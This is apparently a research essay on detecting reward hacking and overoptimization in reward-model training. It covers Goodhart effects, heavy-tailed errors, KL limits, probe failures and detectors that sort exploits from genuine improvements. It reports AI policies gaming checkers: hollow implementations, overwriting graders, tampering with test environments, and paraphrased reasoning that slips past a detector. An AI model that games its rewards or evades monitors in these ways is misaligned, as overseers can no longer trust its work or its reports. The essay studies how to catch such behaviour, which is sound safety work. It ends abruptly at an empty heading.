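A reward model infers the gold reward from people's choices, and several rewards may fit the same choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. Their setting has a finite set of states and actions, with a reward for each step. In one case, which is close to reward modelling, people compare whole sequences of steps and prefer sequence A to sequence B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), up to a scale factor.

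Even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, the reward can still vary in two ways. It can take any value on steps that no sequence can reach, and it can move between the steps of a sequence as long as every sequence's total changes by the same constant. Neither matters for finding the best behaviour in the same environment, and the researchers say that the ambiguity left by most kinds of data is harmless for this purpose.

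Answering a prompt in one step is more favourable to the detector than the two worlds suggest. Every response is reachable, so unlimited comparisons would reveal the gold reward of the rare responses up to a constant, and worlds A and B would produce different comparisons. But real reward models learn from limited comparisons, mostly of responses that models were already writing. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the reachable states are very different after training, the learned reward in those states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

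A much smaller change can be enough when the reward comes from demonstrations of good behaviour. Suppose an action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal probability and has an average reward of 1. Demonstrations can't distinguish rewards of 2 and 0 for the two outcomes from rewards of 0 and 2, or of 100 and −98. If the action always leads to outcome 1 after deployment, its reward could be 2, 0 or 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity arises for every state and action whose consequences change, provided rewards may depend on the outcome.

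Raters may also be mistaken. If they preferred the letter full of superlatives, the superlatives may be valuable, or the raters may be easily impressed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner, because a planner can produce the same behaviour regardless of the reward. The observer in their theorem already knows what the person would do in every situation, so observing the person for longer can't help.

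Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't let an observer identify what the person wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and merely happens to act this way. The explanation that the person wants the exact opposite of the true reward, and plans in the exactly opposite way, is about as simple as the true one. These results assume a programming language in which basic operations such as negation have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones.

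They propose adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions like these.

### Features that pass a consistency test

Researchers have also looked for a pattern that only truth would leave inside a model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search*, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The method turns a question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

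[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. The method needs no labels. "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", which introduced it, argues that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show that a probe can score perfectly on both terms of the contrast-consistent search loss, consistency and confidence, by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let h = 1 if a question has an even number of letters and h = 0 if it doesn't. A probe that gives "yes" a probability of p⁺ = h and "no" a probability of p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms exactly zero, the best possible result, but it has learned only whether the number of letters is even.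 A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a probe has found the truth.

The theorem proves that such probes exist, but the researchers acknowledge that training might never find them. To test this, they used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and film reviews that the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly separated the prompts by the added word, and so did contrast-consistent search in a substantial number of its 50 runs. When the prompt contained a character's opinion of the review, the methods predicted that opinion. The experiments cover a few methods, and the researchers only hypothesize that future ones will have the same problem.

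### How far the worst case reaches

Worlds A and B can both exist only if the same words can deserve a high gold reward in one and a low gold reward in the other. This can't happen with a mathematical proof, because its validity is the same in every world, so a detector that can follow the proof doesn't face a tie. Moya and colleagues get their result by allowing every assignment of right and wrong that fits the checker, including ones in which an obvious arithmetic mistake counts as correct. A monitor that knows arithmetic can rule these out. The argument is much stronger when quality depends on something outside the text. Medical advice may be good or bad depending on facts that the response doesn't contain, and a recommendation letter can be worthless because the event it describes never happened.

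The proof also concerns the worse of the two worlds, and they need not be equally likely. Suppose 95% of the unusual high-scoring responses that people checked in the past were exploits. If that pattern continues, a detector that flags all such responses will be wrong only 5% of the time, but it will flag every genuine improvement among them. If losing an improvement is 10 times as bad as letting an exploit through, flagging is worthwhile only when the chance of an exploit is above 91%.

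Assumptions can work well in practice even when a proof shows that they must sometimes fail. After their impossibility result, Garg and colleagues present a method that sets a confidence threshold on labelled data, so that the share of examples below it equals the classifier's known error rate. The share of new examples below the threshold is then the estimated error on the new data. Across many datasets and kinds of shift, the estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. Reward training is probably a harder case than most of these because, unlike a photograph, a policy under training changes in whatever way raises the score of the model judging it.

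### Knowing what exploits usually look like

A detector can do better than flagging everything unusual if exploits and improvements tend to look different. Suppose that, among responses people have already checked, 60% of exploits used many superlatives and only 5% of improvements did, and that a new response is equally likely to be either. If the new response uses many superlatives, it has a 92% chance of being an exploit. If it doesn't, the chance is 30%. But these estimates depend on people having judged the earlier responses.

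Such records are growing. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) collects 3,632 exploit trajectories from 331 tasks. Its compilers told models to look for ways to pass the checkers on 1,860 tasks without solving them as intended, then sorted the results with a language model and some manual checks. The most common category, "hollow implementation", appears in 2,243 trajectories and presumably means code with the outline of a solution but little inside. Knowledge of reward models also provides clues. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) gives text style and answer length as examples of features that reward models learn to reward because they merely correlate with what people prefer.

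Detectors built on this kind of experience can be very accurate. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a 14-million-parameter detector that matched a leading language model at ranking hacks above clean behaviour, at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost. But the detector relied mostly on the agents' written reasoning. A version trained without the reasoning had an AUROC (the probability that a detector ranks a random hack above a random clean case) of 0.76. Paraphrasing the reasoning let 23% of hacks escape detection. The training data came from three agent models, and nobody has tested the detector on models with other architectures.

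To measure how well such experience transfers to a new source, Quan and colleagues trained a detector on all but one of their sources and tested it on the one they had left out. AUROC improved on five of the six, which is good evidence that exploits have common features. Without extra training, though, the four strongest of the judges they tested on every source were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of multi-step tool use than on the other sources, and the share of hacks they caught fell by about 25 percentage points. These judges recognised nearly every program that overwrote its own grader, but they were right on only 54% to 72% of cases in which the model had interfered with its test environment, although there were at most 43 of these. Quan and colleagues caution that the sources also differ in length, task and format, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

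New exploits are a particular problem because a detector mostly removes familiar ones. Suppose a policy finds 100 exploits, of which 90 resemble known ones and 10 don't, and the detector catches 95% of the familiar exploits and none of the new ones. About 4.5 familiar exploits and all 10 new ones remain, so the share of new ones rises from 10% to 69%. Training that penalizes flagged responses strengthens this effect, because the policy can still earn reward from exploits the detector misses. The detector can also flag good answers. For example, if it has learned to treat length as a sign of gaming, it will flag an answer that is long because the question needed it.

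Everitt and colleagues considered which general assumptions could replace a record of past exploits. They assume that some states are certainly safe and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. They reject the natural assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because every example of corruption in their introduction violates it. Even with the two assumptions they do make, they prove that agents that reason carefully about the corruption can suffer nearly the maximum regret.

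### Learning where a model goes wrong

The most direct reply to the two-worlds argument comes from research on monitoring models after deployment. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) presents a method that raises an alarm when a model's error has risen by more than an agreed amount and ignores harmless changes in the data. Its guarantee on false alarms holds for any kind of shift if the error measure is bounded, but it requires true labels for at least some of the new data. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement.

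The method trains a second model, the *error estimator*, on earlier labelled data to predict how wrong the main model will be on each input. It then uses other labelled data to choose a threshold, so that most inputs with predicted errors above it really do have high errors. Next, it measures the share of new inputs above the threshold, subtracts the share of false flags expected from the labelled data, and allows a margin for chance. It raises an alarm if what remains is above the earlier level. The estimator only has to rank most large errors above most small ones, so it doesn't need to predict their size accurately.

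The method can detect harmful shifts even when its error estimators are weak. In experiments on four datasets about subjects such as house prices and bicycle hire, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. Over several thousand simulated shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from different American states and years, only 1.9% of its alarms were false, but it detected just 48% of the harmful shifts. An alternative that tracked the average predicted error detected 1%.

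The simulated shifts probably favoured the estimator. The researchers weakened each main model by removing most or all of some group from its training data, then simulated a shift by gradually bringing that group back. As they describe it, only the main model's training data lost these cases. The estimator's data came from a separate portion, so it could learn from labelled examples that the main model did badly on them before the shift made them more common.

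The same approach could apply to a reward model, where the error is the difference between its score and the gold reward. An estimator trained on human-checked responses might learn, for instance, that the reward model overrates flattery, and could then flag new flattery without further human judgment. This would be useful in world A if the rare responses resembled errors people had already found.

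In world B, however, the estimator gives a rare response the same predicted error. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that flagged inputs with low true error are no more common after the shift than they were in the labelled data. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. They note that a large violation would require a shift aimed specifically at rare inputs with low true errors and high predicted errors. Reward training in world B can produce that shift. If the estimator predicts large errors for the rare responses, training takes them from 0.1% of the policy's output to about 96%, and nearly every flag is false. The estimator could also wrongly predict a large error for the letter about the mislabelled bottle if most of the unconventional letters in the earlier data had been bad ones that the reward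 model overrated.

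## How do regressional and extremal Goodhart effects change what a detector can see?

The rare responses in worlds A and B were designed to stand out, so a novelty signal could at least find them. But reward models also make errors on ordinary responses, so the highest-scoring response can be overrated without being unusual. Whether a detector has anything unusual to find depends on how the proxy reward differs from the gold reward.

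*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, expand an earlier discussion by Garrabrant into four categories, of which regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection for a high proxy score. In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error, so the chosen item is worse than its score. In *extremal Goodhart*, selection reaches a region where the proxy's usual relation to the goal no longer holds. (Causal Goodhart arises when somebody's intervention changes the relation between proxy and goal, and adversarial Goodhart when an agent with other goals does so.)

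### The best of 1,000 ordinary responses

Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of the gold reward and an error, which are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer draws 1,000 responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's proxy reward therefore averages about 4.58. The gold reward and error have the same variance, so each contributes about 2.29 on average.

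The winner's score is twice its real quality, but the winner is still better than about 99% of the reference policy's responses. Choosing by gold reward would have given a response with a quality of 3.24, about 0.95 higher than the winner's. The chance that the winner is worse than an average response is below 1 in 1,000.

A novelty detector has nothing unusual to find here, because the winner is one of 1,000 ordinary draws from the reference policy. If a response's score is unrelated to its probability, the winner is no more improbable than the losers. Its distance from typical responses hardly changes either. If the score is a weighted sum of the 128 features in the InfoRM detector described earlier, winning raises the squared distance from about 128 to about 138 on average, while the detector flags responses above 168. The KL divergence of this selection procedure is 5.9 nats, but that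 measures how strongly the procedure concentrates on a few responses, not how unusual each one is.

Nor should a detector flag the winner, which is a good response with an inflated score. The useful correction is to lower the score. Gao and colleagues give the formula for normal gold reward and normal error. With both averages at zero, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score u is

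u · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

The developer can see only the sum of the two variances. With the same proxy scores, the winner's expected gold reward would be 4.35 if gold reward made up 95% of that sum, but only 0.23 if it made up 5%. Estimating gold reward's share takes some human judgments, but these can be of other responses of the same ordinary kind.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four, because no inexact measure can avoid it. It is also fairly mild, at least when the error is like the one in this example.

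### Leaving the familiar region

*Embedded Agency (2019)* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation (estimating inside the range of the data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it). The extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two forms.

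In the form of extremal Goodhart called *model insufficiency*, the proxy is too simple, but this does little harm in the region where it was fitted. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. They have seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

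In an invented example, a reply of L hundred words has a gold reward of 2L − 0.2L², so quality rises with length up to 500 words and then falls. People have compared only replies of up to 200 words, and the reward model has fitted the straight line 1.6L.

| Length | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 200 words | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 500 words | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 words | 16.0 | 0.0 |

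The line is never wrong by more than 0.2 within the familiar range, but it is wrong by 16 at 1,000 words. A novelty signal based on length would flag the 1,000-word reply, but it would also flag the 500-word reply, which is the best possible. Every reply between 200 and 800 words is better than any in the familiar range.

A detector that flagged only replies longer than 800 words would work perfectly in this example. But that threshold is hard to choose from the familiar data, where the curve bends only slightly. If the curve bent the other way by the same amount (a gold reward of 1.2L + 0.2L²), a 1,000-word reply would have a gold reward of 32, twice its proxy reward, and the detector would reject the best replies.

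The reward model's uncertainty wouldn't settle the matter either if the developer calculates it by assuming the relation is a straight line. More comparisons of short replies make the estimate of the line's slope more precise, so the calculated uncertainty at 1,000 words shrinks towards zero while the error there stays at 16.

In the other form, *change in regime*, the proxy may be exactly right in the familiar region, but a different relation holds outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for. The shower that short-circuits the house robot's reward sensor is another example. With model insufficiency, a more flexible model and very precise data might reveal the bend from inside the familiar region, though they warn that this is often difficult. With a change in regime, the familiar data may contain no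 trace of what happens outside that region.

Novelty is informative about extremal Goodhart, because a response has to leave the familiar region before it can fail in this way. A developer can largely rule out extremal Goodhart for a response well inside that region. Outside it, the developer no longer has evidence that the proxy reward tracks quality, which is a good reason to ask people about the response. Novelty isn't evidence that the response is bad, though, because a new kind of improvement also has to leave the familiar region.

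### When a few errors are enormous

The Gaussian example was mild partly because very large errors are so rare under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, work out what happens when they are more common. They call a quantity X *heavy-tailed* if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

This means that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws have this property, and normal distributions don't.

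Their first theorem concerns how little a policy has to change to raise the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. Suppose the chance that a reference response has an error above x is 1/x³ for any x of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A new policy writes ordinary responses 99% of the time and draws the other 1% from these rare responses, whose errors average 1,500.

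1. The policy's average error rises by about 15.
2. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.01 · ln(0.01/10⁻⁹), less a small correction, or 0.15 nats.
3. Now let the policy use errors above 1,000,000 instead, once in every 100,000 responses. The average error still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

As the errors get larger, a policy can use them proportionally less often, while the KL divergence added by each use grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. Kwa and colleagues let the average proxy reward rise slowly as the KL divergence shrinks to prove that some policy reaches any average proxy reward at any KL divergence above zero.

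If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 15²/2, or 112.5 nats, and 0.0003 nats would raise it by only about 0.02. The same limit applies to the gold reward if it is light-tailed, so the policy in step 3 gains 15 points of proxy reward while its gold reward can hardly change. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, meaning that the trained policy is no better than the reference policy, not that it is much worse. They extend the result to language models by noting that a model builds its response by appending tokens and that the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over texts, some policy can produce it.

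By contrast, they prove that if gold reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, the best policy's gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. The same difference between light and heavy tails appears when a developer accepts responses above a proxy threshold and keeps raising it. The average gold reward of accepted responses grows without limit if the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, but returns to the average of all responses if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed. For example, if gold reward and error are independent normal quantities that add up to 10, the most likely split is 5 and 5. If the error instead follows the power law above, the most likely split is an error of about 10 and an ordinary gold reward.

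These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed KL penalty more likely increases both KL and proxy reward, and potentially gold reward too. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to hold KL at a target.

A developer who watches only the KL divergence would notice almost nothing unusual in the 0.15-nat policy. The individual exploits stand out more. If they are as varied as ordinary replies, each has a surprisal of about 221 nats under the reference policy, about a tenth more than the 200 nats of a typical 400-token reply. If the InfoRM detector flagged every exploit, the share of flagged responses would rise from about 1% to about 2%. But rare, excellent responses could produce the same readings, because the first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including gold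 reward.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) compares the tails of gold reward and error. The table gives the results for independent errors as selection on the proxy becomes stricter.

| Gold reward | Error | Result of stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Gold reward keeps rising, and its correlation with the proxy among top scorers fades very slowly |
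| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Gold reward rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Gold reward rises, then falls back to the average of all responses |
| Power law with the heavier tail | Power law | The proxy becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law with the lighter tail | Power law | Among top scorers, higher proxy reward goes with lower gold reward |

The negative correlation arises because a power-law error that exceeds a large value exceeds it, on average, by an amount proportional to that value. With a threshold of 10 and an error whose density falls as x^(−3.5), a response with a gold reward of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and those that pass average a score of 16.7. A response with a gold reward of 1 needs an error of only 9, and those that pass average 16.0. Among the responses that pass, the very highest scores therefore belong disproportionately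 to the worse ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on safe selection from such cases. Even if the proxy and gold reward have a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive. Best-of-1,000 keeps the top 0.1%, far below that 14%. In another case, where both follow power laws, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in 4 million, so a developer who tested the proxy under weaker selection would have found it reliable.

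### What the proxy scores reveal about the tails

Every response has a proxy score, so a detector can use the distribution of these scores without human labels. Kwa and colleagues examined this distribution for two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and also scored 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat with Starling.

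The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The researchers also applied the Hill estimator, which uses a sample's largest values to estimate how quickly its tail shrinks. If the tail is heavy, the estimate should settle at a steady value, but it didn't on the Llama texts. They consider these texts a more relevant test than random tokens, since no developer starts from a policy that writes random tokens.

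Random samples rarely contain extreme cases, so an automated search also looked for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.2 but had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search found none of the exploits described by the heavy-tail theorem, which gain high reward with little divergence from the chat model.

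*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards (2026)* also reports that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data, so its experiments had to create heavy tails artificially by distorting the scores. The paper treats rare, very large scores as plausible when the data shift or the reward model is badly calibrated.

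If the proxy scores are light-tailed, the gold reward and the error are probably both light-tailed too. Two heavy tails could cancel each other, but Kwa and colleagues don't expect this in practice. If the proxy scores are heavy-tailed, the gold reward, the error or both are heavy-tailed, and we can't tell which from the scores. A heavy tail could mean that the reward model has enormous errors or that a few responses really are enormously better. Kwa and colleagues give share trading as an example where the gains are real. Profits are heavy-tailed, so capping an agent's reward to remove the tail would also remove its incentive to account for huge gains and losses.

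*Best-of-Tails (2026)* describes the tail of the reward scores separately for each prompt, with a parameter inspired by the Hill estimator. The scores run from 0 to 1, and a heavy tail means that many responses score near the maximum. Treating each prompt separately is sensible because some prompts probably leave much more room for extreme scores than others. But the parameter describes only the proxy reward, and a prompt with many top scores may simply be easy.

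Sampling also limits what a developer can learn. If a kind of exploit makes up one in a million reference responses, 16,000 samples have a 1.6% chance of containing any. Reward training can still make that kind of exploit common. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out heavier tails somewhere among the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences.

### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring results for light tails assume that the error is independent of the gold reward, which is probably false for real reward models. In the length example, replies beyond 500 words get worse as the error grows.

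Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. Suppose gold reward and error are jointly normal with average 0, where a is the variance of the gold reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. As the proxy threshold m grows, the average gold reward of the responses above it approaches

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They prove that if the variance a is larger than the variance b, this grows without limit whatever the covariance c, because a covariance can't exceed √(ab) in size and so a + c is always positive. They call the case *benign* because the growth continues even though the correlation between proxy and gold reward among top scorers fades to zero.

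When the error varies more than the gold reward, the expected gold reward of the top-scoring response can become negative. Let a be 1, b be 4 and c be −1.5, so that bad responses tend to be heavily overrated. The proxy's variance is then 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, and its distribution is the same normal curve as in the first example of this section. But the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses, at 4.58, now has an expected gold reward of −1.15 instead of 2.29. The distribution of proxy scores can't distinguish the two cases, and neither involves a heavy tail. In the second case, the winner is expected to be worse than the average reference response, but it need not look unusual.

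Kwa and colleagues give a different kind of counterexample. The gold reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the gold reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality and all the tails are light. Yet a very high score nearly always comes from a middling response with a large error, because excellent responses have no error to raise their scores. Kwa and colleagues state that the average gold reward above the threshold falls to 0 as the threshold rises. Calculating the probabilities gives a limit of 1 instead, but either way the gold reward stops improving, and this reward model would have passed a check on the tails.

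In principle, stricter selection can drive the average gold reward towards minus infinity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of gold reward, because the error's tail is heavier for worse responses. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, gold reward can't fall below 0, and lower gold reward goes with larger errors. As selection tightens, gold reward falls towards 0, and surprisingly it does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. With a threshold of 10 and a smallest error of 1, their formula gives an average gold reward of about 0.01 for a power law with shape 3 and 0.001 for shape 4.

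El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a content recommender whose designers underestimate how much users' tastes follow what they have already watched. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, estimated and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest estimate had a true satisfaction score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They caution that the simulation is too simple to be strong evidence about real systems, but it shows that a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that the item with the highest estimate is good.

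### How gold reward falls in a controlled test

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments are the classic measurement of how these effects play out during optimization. For best-of-n selection, they fitted the rise and fall described earlier, d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning they fitted

gold reward = d(α − β log d)

with different constants. This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n. It therefore falls more gradually after the peak. The best-of-n formula passed a real test. They chose it from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

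The same KL divergence reflects different amounts of optimization in best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection stays close to the starting policy, and its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy that the last step produced, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gold reward therefore rises and later falls at much larger KL divergences in reinforcement learning. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

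Even within reinforcement learning, KL divergence was a poor control. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold reward, so it had about the same effect as stopping early. This result may depend heavily on the training settings. A small, well-aimed change can also alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL, and the heavy-tail theorem describes an extreme case. A KL threshold set on best-of-n data would therefore raise false alarms throughout reinforcement learning, and one set on reinforcement learning data would miss the decline in gold reward under best-of-n.

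Gao and colleagues attribute the α term in their fitted curves to regressional Goodhart, which makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward from the start. Regressional Goodhart alone, with normal gold reward and normal or small bounded error, could never make gold reward fall as proxy reward rose. Gold reward did fall, so there must have been either a different kind of error or a different Goodhart effect. They attribute most of the fall, and so the β term, to extremal Goodhart, as policies leave the reward model's training distribution. These are interpretations of fitted constants, and the experiments didn't isolate either effect.

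Kwa and colleagues also have to explain the fall in gold reward, because open reward models looked light-tailed and, by their theorem, light-tailed errors that are independent of the gold reward prevent it. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the gold reward, but they allow that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the models Gao and colleagues used had heavier tails. Dependent errors are compatible with the extremal explanation, since a reward model that extrapolates badly will make errors that depend on where a response lies and how good it is.

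### Asking for new labels along the way

If extremal Goodhart comes from leaving the region that people have judged, then collecting new judgments as the policy moves should reduce it. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect for a developer who covers the total distance d in k equal legs and trains a new reward model before each one. Adding up the k legs gives

d(α − β log d + β log k)

With k legs, the gain over a single run is βd log k. For invented values of α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, the final gold reward is about 3.1 after a single run and about 7.3 after four legs. The α term stays the same, so the regressional effect remains however often the developer collects new labels. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant across legs and that distances add up, and it must fail for very short legs.

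Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such a process for four rounds. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. In each round, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the large model chose between them, and the researchers trained a new proxy on those choices before optimizing the policy again.

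Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round as the proxies came closer to the gold model's preferences. Training each new proxy on labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method.

The direction agrees with Gao and colleagues' prediction. The slowdown also loosely agrees, since log k rises by 0.69 from one round to two but only by 0.29 from three to four. The experiment isn't a clean test, because it didn't hold the total distance fixed or measure α and β separately. The formula's regressional effect alone can't explain the remaining overoptimization, because it would slow the rise in gold reward but never reverse it. The overoptimization may come from the distance the policy still travels within each round before anybody judges its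 new responses.

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was reliable but limited how far optimization could go. Policies that carried over their earlier training often failed to recover from exploits learned in the first rounds. Those exploits had become part of the policy that supplied the next round's responses, so a novelty signal measured against the latest policy would score them as familiar.

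## What happens when a model's outputs become better than its training data?

Novelty is a better warning sign in a weak model than in a strong one. If a model writes much worse than the people whose text it learned from, nearly all of its unusual responses are mistakes or exploits. A stronger model sometimes departs from its training data because it has found something better, so a flag from the same detector would be much weaker evidence of an exploit.

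### The same 900 flags

Suppose a detector flags 90% of exploits and also 90% of genuine improvements. Developers run it on 1,000 unusual outputs from each of two models. Of the weaker model's outputs, 900 are exploits, compared with 300 of the stronger model's.

| Per 1,000 unusual outputs | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 900 | 300 |
| Genuine improvements | 100 | 700 |
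| Flagged exploits | 810 | 270 |
| Flagged improvements | 90 | 630 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 30% |

The last row is the detector's *precision*. Bayes' rule gives it as

precision = s·f_E / (s·f_E + (1 − s)·f_I)

where s is the share of exploits among the unusual outputs, and f_E and f_I are the chances that the detector flags an exploit and an improvement. If f_E and f_I are equal, they cancel and the precision is simply s. A flag then adds nothing to what the developers already knew about how common exploits are.

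The detector flags 900 outputs from each model, so developers who only count flags would see no difference between the models. Discarding every flagged output removes 810 exploits and 90 improvements from the weaker model, but 270 exploits and 630 improvements from the stronger one.

A detector that can partly tell exploits from improvements also loses precision, but less. If it flags 90% of exploits and 30% of improvements, its precision is 96% on the weaker model and 56% on the stronger one. To reach 90% precision on the stronger model, it would have to flag exploits 21 times as often as improvements.

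A weak model can hardly produce improvements, so nearly all of its unusual high-scoring outputs are exploits. A stronger model can produce more improvements, but it is also better at finding exploits, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt saw in their simulated environments. The share of exploits among its unusual high-scoring outputs could therefore be almost anything. Developers can't assume that the share they learned from an earlier model still holds, and to measure it again they need somebody to check a sample of the new outputs.

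### What a limit on novelty costs

Instead of judging unusual outputs one at a time, developers can limit how far training moves the policy, usually by limiting its KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer, in any wording, with probability p, and the new policy gives it with probability q. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at least

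q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The new policy achieves this minimum if it preserves the relative probabilities among the different wordings of the answer and among all the other responses. The table shows the minimum for an answer that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 responses.

| How often the new policy gives the answer | Smallest possible KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.6 nats |
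| 50% | 3.9 nats |
| 90% | 8.0 nats |
| Always | 9.2 nats |

A limit below 9.2 nats excludes every policy that always gives this answer. Because the formula has no term for quality, the limit also excludes every policy that always gives an equally rare exploit.

Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats, but it gives the rare answer at most 9.5% of the time, because 1,000 draws usually don't include it. Most of that divergence comes from picking the highest-scoring of the ordinary responses. A policy with the same divergence could give the rare answer about 71% of the time, but only if training targeted that answer and changed nothing else.

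A policy has to diverge further from the reference policy to reliably write long answers that need many good choices. Suppose a proof has twenty steps, and the reference policy gets each one right a third of the time. It writes the whole proof about once in 3.5 billion attempts, so a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of at least about 22 nats from the reference. A KL limit that suits short answers could therefore rule out a long proof in which no single step is unusual.

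A limit on KL divergence can also cap the average quality of a policy's responses. The earlier bound for a normally distributed error also holds for a normally distributed gold reward, so a policy with a KL divergence of d can raise the average by at most √(2d) standard deviations. Doubling the maximum gain therefore requires four times the KL. The maximum is 1.4 standard deviations at 1 nat, 3.4 at 5.9 nats and 4.3 at 9.2 nats. If the gold reward is heavy-tailed, a KL limit does not cap the average.

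### The case for accepting the cost

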